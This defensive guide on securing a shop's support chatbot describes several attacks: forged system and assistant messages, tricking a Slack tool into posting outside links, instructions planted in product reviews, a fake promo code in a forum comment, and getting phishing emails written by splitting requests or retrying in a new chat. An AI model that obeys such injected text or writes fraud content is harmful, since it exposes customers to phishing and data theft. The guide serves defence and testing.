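Comparing a customer's email address with the one on file takes no judgment, so ordinary software can do it with the same result every time. OWASP recommends using ordinary software for all permission checks, because they have to be predictable and auditable. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its new list, Steve Wilson, founder of the project behind it, advised developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

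At Copperwick, a signed-in customer's question about an order could go through the following steps.

1. When the customer signs in, the server stores their customer number with the session. The model never handles this number.
2. The customer asks about order 58213, and the model requests the order tool with that order number.
3. The server adds the customer number from the session and searches for an order that matches both.
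4. If there is a match, the server returns the delivery status and date. If not, it returns "no such order", whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else.

A jailbreak achieves very little here, because a manipulated model can at most request information about the same customer's other orders. The identical reply in step 4 also prevents a visitor from finding out which order numbers are real.

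An easy mistake is to let the model fill in the customer number along with the order number. The tool will seem to work in demonstrations, because the model normally copies the right number from the conversation. But a visitor can supply someone else's number, and the server will accept it.

The tool should return only what the answer needs. Kaya and colleagues found that, on the most popular plugin, the network traffic during a chat contained the details of each tool call and its raw result. If Copperwick's tool returned the customer's whole record, a visitor could read all of it in the browser even if the bot mentioned only the delivery date. This is mostly a minor problem when visitors see their own records, but those records may include staff notes or a fraud score.

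The tool's access to the database matters too. An order tool needs to read only a few columns of one table, but a general tool that lets the model write database queries can reach every customer's records. Kaya and colleagues found custom tools on live bots, and leaked descriptions suggest that these included database access and password recovery. In their simulation, stricter system prompts did almost nothing to stop visitors from misusing a tool. OWASP suggests using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the access its task requires.

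Visitors who have not signed in should get public information only, such as product details and the returns policy. An order number does not prove who they are, because many shops number orders in sequence and a stranger can guess one. To help people who bought something without an account, Copperwick's server can email a six-digit code to the address on the order and have the visitor enter it in a form.

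If the server allows three attempts per code, a guesser has a three-in-a-million chance of getting it right. But someone who tried this on 20,000 orders would have about a 6% chance of opening one, and Copperwick's customers would receive 20,000 unexpected emails. The server should limit how many codes one visitor can request, and alert staff if the total suddenly rises.

### Confirming changes through a contact already on file

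An unauthorized lookup discloses one record, but an unauthorized change can lock the owner out and give an attacker access to everything else in the account. The server should therefore require another check before making changes, even when the customer has signed in, because someone may have borrowed the customer's phone or stolen the session. Before changing an email address or sending a refund to a new card, it should ask for confirmation through a contact that was on file before the conversation began.

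Meta's assistant sent a confirmation code to the address that the attacker had just supplied, so the code could confirm only that the attacker had access to that inbox. If the code had gone to the owner's existing address, the attacker would have needed access to that inbox, and the owner would have received a warning. The Decoder suggests sending the code to the existing address or notifying a device that the owner has already verified.

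The confirmation should describe the exact change, with details such as the last digits of the new card. The server should write it from a template, because letting the bot compose its own emails creates other risks.

Identity checks based on information that anyone can collect are much weaker. Meta sometimes asked for a video selfie, and attackers reportedly passed this check with AI-generated clips made from the victims' public photos. Security questions about a customer's address or birthday have the same flaw, especially after a data leak.

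Meta turned off the assistant, cancelled the unused reset links and made affected users choose new passwords. Before bringing the tool back, it promised to check email addresses against the account's existing information "before any password reset is initiated", according to GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot lets hackers break into*. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

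A check against the existing email address fails customers who have lost access to it, and these customers are among the people most likely to need account recovery. The operator must either leave some of them locked out or let some thieves in. Staff can reduce both errors by reviewing these cases by hand, notifying every old contact and waiting a few days for an objection. This is slow and costs money, and it works only if customers can reach the staff. Victims of the Instagram thefts told reporters that they could not reach a person through the normal support channels, and a manual review reportedly took days, long enough for thieves to sell the account.

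The choice is easier for Copperwick. A customer who is locked out can open a new account, and staff can find old orders from the payment details, so the shop loses little by not letting the bot recover accounts. If customers want to change their email address, password or payment card, the bot can link to the account page, where the website's existing checks apply. Customers often need to change a delivery address quickly, though, because the parcel may leave within hours. Copperwick could give the bot a tool that changes only the delivery address, works only on orders that have not shipped, and requires a code sent to the email address on the order.

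## Preventing use of the bot for phishing and prohibited content

Copperwick's server writes confirmation emails from a template because a stranger might otherwise get the bot to send their own words under the shop's name. Fraudsters could use such emails for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords, card details or money. A support bot can write a deceptive message for a fraudster to send from another account. It can also email the message from the company's address, post it in the staff chat, or show it to another visitor who has only asked about a product.

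If an attacker uses the bot only to write a phishing message, the main protection is the model's refusal, and the company's name need not be involved. If the bot sends the message or shows it to victims, they may believe it because they trust the company, but ordinary software can block most of these messages without judging the text.

### Getting a model to write the message

The provider's safety training covers phishing, but users have long been able to get around it. Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. The models refused direct requests for a phishing attack but produced working phishing websites when the researchers asked for the parts in innocent-sounding terms. According to the paper, this needs no jailbreak, but it resembles the splitting technique that worked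 best in Zhang's customer-service tests.

Two years later, Reuters tested six chatbots in an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. The chatbots mostly refused obviously fraudulent requests, but all six wrote phishing emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext, such as research or a novel. Grok refused to write an email persuading older people to give up their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. ChatGPT and Meta AI likewise refused another request in one chat and complied in a new one, while Claude and Gemini refused it consistently. A fraudster can therefore often get past a refusal by repeating the request in a new chat.

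Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, ran a more systematic test with Reuters. They sent 40 requests to each of six models, using four styles that ranged from blunt demands to claims that the safety filters were off. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style. The researchers added no instructions of their own, so the models had no domain restriction. A support bot with a good domain restriction would probably refuse more often, though the study doesn't show by how much.

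The reporters also sent the nine most promising of several dozen emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The volunteers received 268 emails in total, so the success rate per email was 4.5%. That is lower than the 5.8% the security company Proofpoint found for simulated phishing emails that its clients sent to their own staff. The comparison is rough, since the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. But it suggests that fraudsters gain more from the low cost of AI-written messages than from their quality.

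### Why phishing text is hard to recognise

ChatGPT first refused to help the reporters with a fake charity appeal, but then gave them what it called "ethical, persuasive fundraising" emails for a fictional non-profit, with places to insert links. A real charity could send the same emails. Heiding and Lermen conclude that content alone generally isn't enough to determine a sender's intention, because a fraudulent message and a legitimate one can be identical.

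The problem is worse for a support bot, whose normal work includes messages about late parcels, refunds and account details. A message asking a customer to follow a link and choose a new delivery time could be helpful or phishing, depending on whether the link leads to the courier's site or a copy of it.

An operator could put a phishing filter in front of the model. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) collected 70,015 requests, half of them for phishing by web page, email, text message or phone call, and tested eight open-weight models. Some models recognised up to 96% of the phishing requests when asked to classify them, but still wrote the content when given the same requests as tasks. Requests for phone scripts succeeded up to 98.5% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that an open-weight model will refuse a phishing request just because it can recognise it.

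The researchers then trained small classifiers to check requests before the model runs, and the best was 98.27% accurate. In 2023, Saha Roy and colleagues had reported that a similar filter was 96% accurate for website requests and 94% for emails. As with the topic filter, most of the messages flagged at a shop would still be genuine. If 100 of Copperwick's 100,000 messages were phishing requests and the filter were equally accurate on phishing and genuine messages, it would catch 98 phishing requests and wrongly flag about 1,730 genuine messages.

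Some of those wrong flags would affect customers who need help. *GuardPhish* took most of its labels from a vote among five open-weight models, which wrongly marked between 5% and 26% of legitimate requests as phishing, mainly because many of these requests asked how to recognise a scam. Copperwick's customers will ask whether an email about their order is real, and a filter that refuses them helps the fraudster. The accuracy figure mainly measures agreement with the models' vote, since human experts decided only the 4% of cases where the models could not agree.

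### What a support bot adds for a fraudster

Fraudsters have better writing tools than a shop's chatbot. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of criminal service. Some package an existing model with a built-in jailbreak. Others, such as WormGPT, use a model retrained to remove its safeguards, which anyone with the model's files can do. The paper also reports that most mainstream model families have uncensored versions.

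Ordinary chat services are also good enough for many criminals. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT for translation, role-play and writing believable replies to victims. Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Dalela (2026) report in *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* that 86% of the phishing attacks they observed over six months involved some AI assistance. Their employer, KnowBe4, sells anti-phishing training, and "some" assistance could be very little, but the figure is consistent with other evidence that fraudsters already have access to AI.

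Phishers might use a support bot to hide their identity from the AI provider. Anthropic told Reuters that it may suspend or end the access of anyone it detects using Claude for phishing. If the request came through Copperwick's bot, Anthropic would see Copperwick's account. The shop could then have to explain a stranger's messages to Anthropic, which is a good reason to keep logs of what each visitor asked.

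If the bot is misused only for writing, however, Copperwick needs little beyond its existing rule against the bot writing emails for customers. Attackers can easily replace the bot's writing skills, but not the shop's email address and website.

### Transcripts sent from the company's address

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails for qualities such as personal detail, sender credibility and suspiciousness. Emails with more credible senders seemed less suspicious (a rank correlation of −0.44, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), as did emails with more personal detail (−0.49). These are correlations across a small set of emails, but they suggest why a fraudster would want a message to come from a shop's real address.

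*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how some support bots make this possible. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, in which businesses pay outsiders to report flaws. His research on customer-service agents earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

Many chatbots offer to email customers a transcript of their conversation. The visitor writes part of that transcript and can influence the bot's replies, so if the bot sends it to somebody else, the recipient gets a stranger's text from the company's address. According to the write-up, most security teams would treat this as a minor finding, perhaps because the email is usually recognizable as a transcript.

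In a more serious case, a chatbot let customers continue a conversation by email but did not properly check who had sent each message. The researchers could pose as a customer and make the bot send that customer a phishing email from the support address. Some bots with access to accounts also acted on requests from faked senders. Operators should therefore give an email no more authority than a message from an anonymous visitor.

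The write-up doesn't name the companies or give the number of bots tested, so it shows that the weakness exists in real products but not how common it is. The features that create this weakness are commercially available. According to the product guide *Email tool*, one shopping assistant can send confirmations to shoppers from the brand's own address. The guide presents the familiar address as an advantage, but it would also help a fraudster.

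### A notification tool that posts a stranger's link

Staff can be targets too. Reuters reported that BMO, a North American bank, blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails a month aimed at its employees. Filters can catch those emails as they arrive from outside, but a message from the company's own chatbot appears inside the workplace, where few people expect an attack.

Kaya and colleagues tested this in their simulated water-bottle shop with a tool that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The bot was supposed to send a short notice to a notifications channel whenever a visitor mentioned the brand or a purchase. The model supplied the channel and the topic. In the attack, the bot was told that its tool instructions had changed. The attack succeeded if the bot posted an outside web address instead of the topic to a channel that the whole organisation could read.

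The table shows the success rates under the same three system prompts as before.

| Role of the attacker's message | Models | Loose prompt | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (ordinary message) | 5 OpenAI | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| User (ordinary message) | 3 Anthropic | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| User (ordinary message) | 3 Google | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Assistant (forged) | All 11 | 48% | 67% | 71% |
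| System (forged) | 5 OpenAI | 30% | 40% | 60% |

Ordinary messages never got these bots to write code under the stricter prompts, but they led the bots to misuse the tool in more than a third of runs under every prompt. Most of Anthropic's failures came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which complied every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The paper's text gives a range of 20–100% across providers for ordinary messages, which doesn't match the near-zero results for OpenAI's models in its table.

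The stricter prompts didn't help because they limit what the bot talks about, and posting a notification is one of its assigned tasks. They made the problem worse with forged messages, and the researchers don't explain why. An operator who tests a bot only by asking for poems and programs learns very little about how its tools can be misused.

Kaya and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions. The new version told the bot to ignore any message that tried to trigger the tool or change its details, and to use only the channel and topics already listed. Attacks succeeded 40–75% less often. This is a useful gain from a few sentences of text, but if it applied equally to Google's models, between a quarter and three-fifths of attempts would still succeed. The bot's server could stop all of them by setting the channel itself and accepting only topics from a list, since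 the tool doesn't need any other channel or topic to work.

Only ten of the bots with tools in the researchers' April 2025 scan used this one, but any tool that lets the model choose a message's recipient and content could have the same weakness.

### Fixing who receives a message and what it says

A chatbot's tool for sending messages is safest when nobody can change the recipient from inside the chat. According to Dartmouth College's *Email Tool*, the model in the college's chat service can email only the logged-in user, and a footer states that the service sent the message on that user's behalf. A user who jailbreaks the model can therefore send phishing emails only to themselves.

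Another option is to let the bot email only the operator's team. *AI Chatbot Actions* describes a support bot that emails staff when a customer asks for a person, reports a bug or asks about prices. This protects outsiders, but the email may still contain a visitor's phishing link. The server should put the visitor's words in a box labeled as text from an unverified visitor and make any links unclickable.

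Copperwick wants to email customers as well, so it also needs to control the wording. The server can send a transcript notice only to the address on a signed-in account, and the notice can say that the chat is available on the customer's account page without including any of it. Visitors without an account can download the transcript in their browser. This is slightly less convenient than email, but it prevents fraudsters from using the bot to email their own text.

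Visitors can still insert their own text into a template through its blanks. If an email greets the customer with whatever name the visitor typed into the chat, the visitor can type a sentence and a web address instead of a name. The server should fill the blanks from the order record. Customers type their own names at the checkout too, so the server should also limit the length of each blank and reject anything that looks like a link or phone number. There should be a limit on how many emails one address can receive in a day. Otherwise someone could use a harmless template to flood a stranger's inbox, and if enough recipients marked the emails as spam, Copperwick's genuine order confirmations might stop getting through.

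The same rule should cover the four-line gift message Copperwick's bot may write. A fraudster could order a cheap baking tin for a stranger, with a card telling them to visit a website and claim a refund. The card would arrive in Copperwick's own box. Copperwick loses nothing by refusing links and phone numbers on cards, although few fraudsters will pay for a tin and postage per victim. Any shop that prints gift cards has this problem, with or without a chatbot.

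Staff approval of each outgoing message is a weaker protection than it seems. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that a person and an AI agent can see different text in the same incoming email, because email formats allow content that only one of them sees. An employee may therefore approve a reply to what looks like a harmless request without seeing the text the agent was responding to. If an operator relies on approval, the approval screen should show the exact text the model read, the recipient and the action the agent will take.

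### Instructions hidden in customer reviews

A fraudster doesn't need a sending tool if indirect prompt injection can make the bot show the message to other visitors. On a shop's website, the easiest place to plant the injected text is often a product review.

Suppose a visitor posts a review of one of Copperwick's pans that includes an instruction to the chatbot. The plugin's crawler copies the whole page without separating the shop's words from the reviewer's. Days later, a customer asks about the pan, and the chatbot retrieves the review and includes it in the model's input. The model may then follow the reviewer's instruction while answering the customer, who has done nothing unusual and can't see the answer's source.

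A jailbreak normally affects only the jailbreaker's own conversation, but a planted review can affect every customer who asks about that product until somebody removes it. The fraudster also doesn't have to be online. Most of the plugins don't show operators the passages their bots retrieve, so an operator may see an odd reply without being able to see what caused it.

Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins collected other people's text in this way. To see how often this happens on real sites, they chose 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the bots on those 36 sites about particular customers' complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

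The 13 shops were exposed, but the researchers found no evidence of an attack and planted nothing themselves. The true number of exposed shops may be higher, because they asked each bot at most five questions and some bots refused to discuss individual customers. The sample covers only one plugin, and shops make up about a tenth of the sites in the survey. Besides reviews, forum posts, guest articles and published support questions can also reach a bot's index.

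### Where the plugin puts retrieved text

A plugin can reduce the risk by putting retrieved passages in the tool role, which has the lowest priority, but only one of the 15 plugins did. Seven used the system role, which gives a reviewer's words the same authority as the operator's. Four used the assistant role and three the user role.

To measure the difference, the researchers planted a comment on a product page in their simulated shop. The comment tried to make the bot search the web for a rival brand of bottle and show the results to a customer who had asked about the original product. They counted an attack as successful only if the bot ran that search and included the links in its answer. They also tested wrapping the passages in tags that mark them as data. The table combines the results for all three system prompts.

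| How the plugin inserts the passage | Success without tags | Success with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 35% | 32% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 29% | 5% |
| User message | 35% | 29% |
| Assistant message | 13% | 19% |
| Tool message | 9% | 8% |

The tool role did best overall, and on some models it did much better than its averages. With tags and either of the two stricter prompts, the attack failed in all 160 runs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It succeeded in 18 of 60 runs on Google's models, and all 18 were on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro.

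Adding the passage to the system prompt was especially risky with more capable models. With the loose prompt and no tags, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted comment nine times in ten and o4-mini every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. The researchers think that more capable models are better at following extra instructions in the system prompt, including those that shouldn't be there. An operator who upgrades the model on a badly designed plugin could therefore make this attack easier.

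The test is limited evidence about phishing because it promoted a rival's bottles and needed a web search tool, which most bots lack. A review that asks the bot to include a link in its answer would need no tool, but the researchers did not test one. They reported the general problem to the vendors of the two most popular plugins, and neither had acted when the paper appeared in November 2025.

### Keeping customer content out of retrieval

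Better labels can't help when the planted text contains a false statement instead of an instruction. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a forum comment that mentioned a nonexistent promotional code. The crawler indexed the comment, and when a customer asked about discounts, the bot quoted the code and cited the comment. In the operator's console, the citation looked like any other internal document. The model answered from the passages supplied, as retrieval is meant to work, so training in the instruction hierarchy would not have prevented this error.

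The more reliable remedy is to keep text written by customers out of the index. Copperwick can load product descriptions and policies from its own catalogue instead of crawling its website. If a plugin offers only a crawler, the shop should give it a short list of pages and exclude reviews, forums and customer profiles. Profiles are easy to miss, and on some sites in the write-up, a customer could choose a username that put their profile at an address the crawler read automatically.

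When reviews share a page with the product description, the operator has to separate the two. Kaya and colleagues built a tool for this called UGCBuster. It groups a page's text by its position in the page's structure, then uses a language model to identify the groups that look like comments, based on signs such as usernames, dates and question-and-answer threads. The operator can then exclude those groups from the index. In a test on three pages from each of ten real shops, the tool found the right areas every time, with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. A shop with 300 product pages would pay around $15 and would have to repeat the check after changing its page design. The 30 pages tested are too few to show how often the tool would miss something.

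Excluding reviews also makes the bot less useful. A customer who wants to know whether a pan's handle gets hot may learn more from 40 reviews than from the product page. Copperwick could have a separate program count how many reviewers mention heat, weight or sticking, and give the bot only the counts. A reviewer could still distort the counts by posting many reviews, but could not use the bot to send other customers a sentence or a link.

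### Prohibited answers from Amazon's Rufus

A shop's bot can also give its own user content that the shop would not want to supply. Dror and Lanyado (2024, *Bad Rufus*) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for the security company Lasso in July 2024. Rufus explained, without any jailbreak, how to make a petrol bomb and suggested places to buy the materials.

Rufus was inconsistent in what it refused. It declined to say where to buy acid, but when asked about a T-shirt and acid together, it declined to help with the T-shirt and listed shops that sold acid. When the researchers asked for products to use in a heist, Rufus refused, but the page showed links to suitable products below its reply. The researchers attribute such results to the combination of retrieval and safety filters. The software that chose the links apparently did not take the refusal into account.

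Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* reports that, in tests from September 2024, a jailbroken Rufus explained how under-age customers could buy alcohol, disclosed its system prompt and advised on which political party to support. Tenable had reported the jailbreak in August, and Amazon replied that it already knew of the problem. According to 0Din's *Ødin Secures the Future of AI Shopping*, Rufus's filters also missed disguised requests that the model could still understand, until Amazon updated the filters.

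Tenable also got Rufus to recommend Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola, and warned that sellers could sway it with reviews and product descriptions. For ethical reasons, Tenable didn't plant any such text, so its test doesn't show that one customer could change another's answers. All three companies sell or promote AI security work, and a few striking screenshots don't show how often an ordinary shopper would get such an answer. 0Din's *Rufus* later rated the assistant low risk, but that rating rests on only four evaluations.

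Amazon renamed the product Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. It draws on customer reviews, community questions and answers, and pages from across the web, and it can now buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set. Customers get a notification and have 24 hours to cancel. That delay is a sensible precaution for any bot that can spend customers' money while relying on text written by strangers.

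### Checking what the visitor sees

An operator can check each reply before it appears. General moderation tools, like those from OpenAI and Amazon, suit content that is harmful whoever reads it, such as instructions for making a petrol bomb. The check should cover everything the page will show, including product links and suggested buttons, because checking only Rufus's text would have missed the shopping list under its refusal. It should also run after any decoding or translation, on the text the visitor will see.

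Moderation is much less effective against phishing, for the reason Heiding and Lermen give. A list of permitted links works better because it doesn't depend on the tone of the message. Copperwick's server can search each reply for web addresses and remove any that don't belong to the shop, its couriers or the few manufacturers it trusts. It also has to find addresses without a prefix such as https://, like the one in the Slack test, since chat and email programs often turn them into links. It should compare the whole site name with the list, not just look for the shop's name in it, since one of the fake bank messages in the Reuters tests used an address that began with an abbreviation of the bank's name.

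Phone numbers, email addresses and discount codes need the same treatment, and the server can check each discount code against the list of current codes. That check would have caught the invented promotion in the forum comment. A planted review could still get the bot to say that a pan is dangerous or that the shop is closing, because no list can cover every false statement.

Copperwick sells knives, so a general moderation tool may cause more trouble for it than for most shops. A filter for violence could block a question about which knife cuts through bone, or the bot's advice on carrying a new knife home legally. Before letting the filter block anything, the shop should run it on a few hundred past questions about knives and read every one it flags.

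## Testing, monitoring and responding to abuse

Running the moderation filter on past questions about knives tests only one part of Copperwick's bot. The shop should test the whole bot before launch, because a change to one part can affect the others. For example, a reminder that makes the model refuse more requests for essays can also make it refuse more questions about pans.

### A test before launch

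Some of the bot's protections are ordinary code, and others depend on the model. One attempt is usually enough to test the ordinary code. If a visitor asks about a stranger's order, for example, the server either compares the customer numbers or it doesn't, and any failure is a bug. The same is true of a forged system message or a message over the length limit. But a model that refuses to write an essay may write it on the next attempt, so Copperwick has to make many attempts and count the failures.

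A small shop could start with these cases:

| Group | Contents | Cases | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine questions | Past emails and chats without names, including odd ones such as the nickel allergy | 200 | Share answered, and share answered correctly |
| Plain off-domain requests | Code, essays, translations, homework, legal questions | 100 | Share refused |
| Reworded requests | The same tasks disguised as questions about pans or orders | 100 | Share refused |
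| Long conversations | Gradual drift, and a new request after the bot has already given in once | 30 | The turn at which the bot leaves its domain |
| Each tool | Attempts to change the recipient, the order number or the text | 20 per tool | The call the model made |
| Each kind of data | Attempts to extract the system prompt, trade prices or a test customer's record | 20 per kind | Whether the data appears in the reply or the network traffic |

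Tools need their own group of tests because a bot that refuses to write code may still misuse its tools. The tester should read the tool log as well as the reply, since a bot can make a harmful call and then write a normal answer. For the data group, Copperwick can plant an invented product code in each place it wants to protect and search the bot's output for those codes.

Copperwick should repeat the genuine, plain and reworded groups in every language its customers use. Kaya and colleagues found chatbot sites in 93 languages, and they cite research suggesting that models comply more readily with malicious requests in languages with little training data. *OffTopicEval* found more refusals in Hindi, including refusals of genuine questions, so a change of language can make a chatbot refuse too much as well as too little.

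The acceptance figure is also uncertain. If the bot wrongly refuses four of the 200 genuine questions, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5%. At 20,000 chats a month, with one genuine question in each, the bot would wrongly refuse between 100 and 1,000 customers a month.

### Testers who change their approach

A fixed list of attacks can make a bot look safer than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which hid malicious instructions in material read by an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They measured the new attacks on tasks they hadn't used to develop them,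 so the result wasn't limited to the development tasks.

That assistant handled email, files and bank payments, and the model is now old, so neither percentage applies to a shop's bot. Copperwick should still give someone who knows its rule a day or two to try to get round it, and add any attacks that work to the test.

The company should also hide half of the test cases from the person who writes the system prompt. Otherwise, that person could rewrite the prompt until the bot refuses all 100 disguised requests in the test, and the score would not show whether it refuses others.

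CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. The five tasks it examined ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and averaging the results hid large differences in how often attacks succeeded and how much damage they could do. At Copperwick, a 5% failure rate is a reason to delay the launch if it applies to changes to delivery addresses, but not if it applies to poems.

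### What a clean result proves

Suppose a trick works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a rate is too high to be consistent with a clean test if it would produce such a test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is therefore given by

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

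A trick that fails in all 10 runs could still have a success rate as high as about 26%, so a zero for any single model and prompt in the water-bottle tests is weak evidence that the trick doesn't work. If it failed in 300 out of 300 runs, the success rate could be as high as about 1%.

An attacker benefits from repeated attempts. If a trick works on average once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A test of 300 runs in which no attack succeeds can't rule out such a trick.

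The table shows how many test runs without a successful jailbreak are needed to limit the success of someone who tries 200 times. The costs are based on GPT-6.1 Terra at half a cent a run, the price of an ordinary answer about an order.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Chance of a success in 200 tries at that rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain | 5 cents |
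| 300 | 1% | 87% | $1.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% | $15 |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% | $58 |

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects that never appear in a trial. For samples above 30, they often use 3/*n* as a quick estimate of the upper limit on the true rate, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The guide also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. A test that searches replies only for Python will miss a bot that writes JavaScript. The 3/*n* rule assumes the conventional 95% confidence level, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for other levels. At 99% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% after 300 clean runs.

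### Why repeating one message isn't enough

Running 11,700 tests costs little, but if they all use the same message, the result applies only to that message. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, so the single-answer test missed a difference between the two models. Innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of 100 or more.

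These requests broke the provider's limits, not an operator's, and current commercial models may be far more consistent. But the pattern probably holds for domain restrictions too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with a separate probability for each message. If message 1 succeeds with probability *p*₁, message 2 with *p*₂ and so on, then

> chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

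A few messages often account for much of the total risk. Suppose Copperwick tests 300 messages once each, and 299 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of jailbreaking its chatbot while the last has a 30% chance. The test has a 68% chance of finding no successful message. But a visitor who sends the last message five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Running each message ten times would give Copperwick a 97% chance of catching that message and would cost about $15 in total.

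Attacks in CAISI's tests also varied in how well they worked. Their average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have kept failing while others worked early.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also use the riskiest messages in a test to forecast results at a larger scale. In one set of forecasts, they used 900 messages to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten. A small shop doesn't need such forecasts, but it can use the same idea by retesting any message that gets through even once. AI companies also have trouble measuring rare behaviours in their own models. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of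 real use loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

### Testing after each change

Copperwick should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool or the plugin, since even a stronger model or a stricter prompt can do worse. A provider can also force a change by retiring a model. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 sites, two of the bots had stopped working for this reason. The operator then has to choose a replacement quickly, and having a test ready makes the choice safer.

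Small differences between two tests may be due to chance. Suppose the old version fails three of 300 cases and the new one fails eight. If their true failure rates were equal, the new version would still account for at least eight of the 11 failures about 11% of the time. Copperwick should rerun the failed cases several times on both versions before it decides.

### What to log

After launch, the shop has to work out from its logs what visitors did. A transcript of the chat window isn't enough, because the model reads much more than the customer sees. For each call to the model, the server should record:

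- the exact messages it sent, with their roles, and the version of the system prompt
- the retrieved passages and the page each came from
- every tool call, with its details and result
- the model's name, the number of tokens and an identifier for the session

Many plugins don't give operators this information. When Kaya and colleagues examined the eight that accepted forged messages, none showed the forgeries in its dashboard. The dashboards displayed the bot's original greeting even if the visitor had deleted or rewritten it, and omitted all system messages, real or forged. An operator would have seen a customer ask for a program and the bot write one. The operator would naturally have concluded that the model had ignored its prompt, and might have spent days rewording the prompt without fixing the vulnerability.

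Most plugins also did not show operators the passages their bots retrieved. On five of these plugins, operators could still find the passages in the model provider's logs. They could also find forged messages there on three of the eight vulnerable plugins. Before buying a plugin, Copperwick can run one test chat and check whether the dashboard shows everything sent to the model.

### Warning signs

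| Harm | Signs in the logs | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing | Unusually many tokens per session, answers that keep reaching the length cap, program code in replies, the same long opening text in many sessions | A customer comparing a dozen products |
| Leaked information | A planted product code or a phrase from the system prompt in a reply, one visitor getting many "no such order" results, a rise in emailed codes | A customer mistyping an order number |
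| Phishing | Links that the server removed from replies, tool calls with a recipient or topic outside the permitted list, one passage appearing in many unrelated answers | A courier with a new web address |

Copperwick should also track total traffic, since limits on each address missed the attack on Vercel's bot. If several customers ask about an email that the shop doesn't remember sending, staff should check the bot's outgoing messages that day.

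Automatic alerts find only what somebody thought to look for, so a person should also read some chats at random. If 1% of chats involve misuse, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading 300 chats a month at half a minute each takes two and a half hours.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

Customers tell a shop's bot their names, addresses and sometimes allergies. A full log of these chats also contains order records and everything else the bot's tools returned, so someone who breaks into the log gets the information that the permission checks protect. Staff who can search the log may also read more than their job requires.

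Copperwick can reduce the risk by replacing card numbers and email addresses with placeholders before it saves a message, and by limiting access to the one or two people who investigate problems. It should also tell visitors, before they type anything, that it keeps the chats and for how long.

Deleting chat text after 30 days would limit what a thief could take, but it would also destroy evidence of slow attacks. According to Meta's dates, attackers exploited its Instagram assistant for just over six weeks. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text after 30 days but keep token counts and a short record of each tool call for six months. The tool records can use internal customer numbers instead of names.

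### The first hours after a report

If a customer tells Copperwick that the bot showed them a stranger's order, the staff won't know whether this happened once or somebody is collecting records.

1. **Switch off the tools.** Staff disable the order tool and every tool that changes or sends anything. The bot can go on answering questions about pans. This takes minutes if the developer has built a switch for each tool, and much longer if not.
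2. **Cap spending.** They cut the daily budget from $110 to about $40, slightly above normal use. This limits the cost and also the number of further attempts a script can make.
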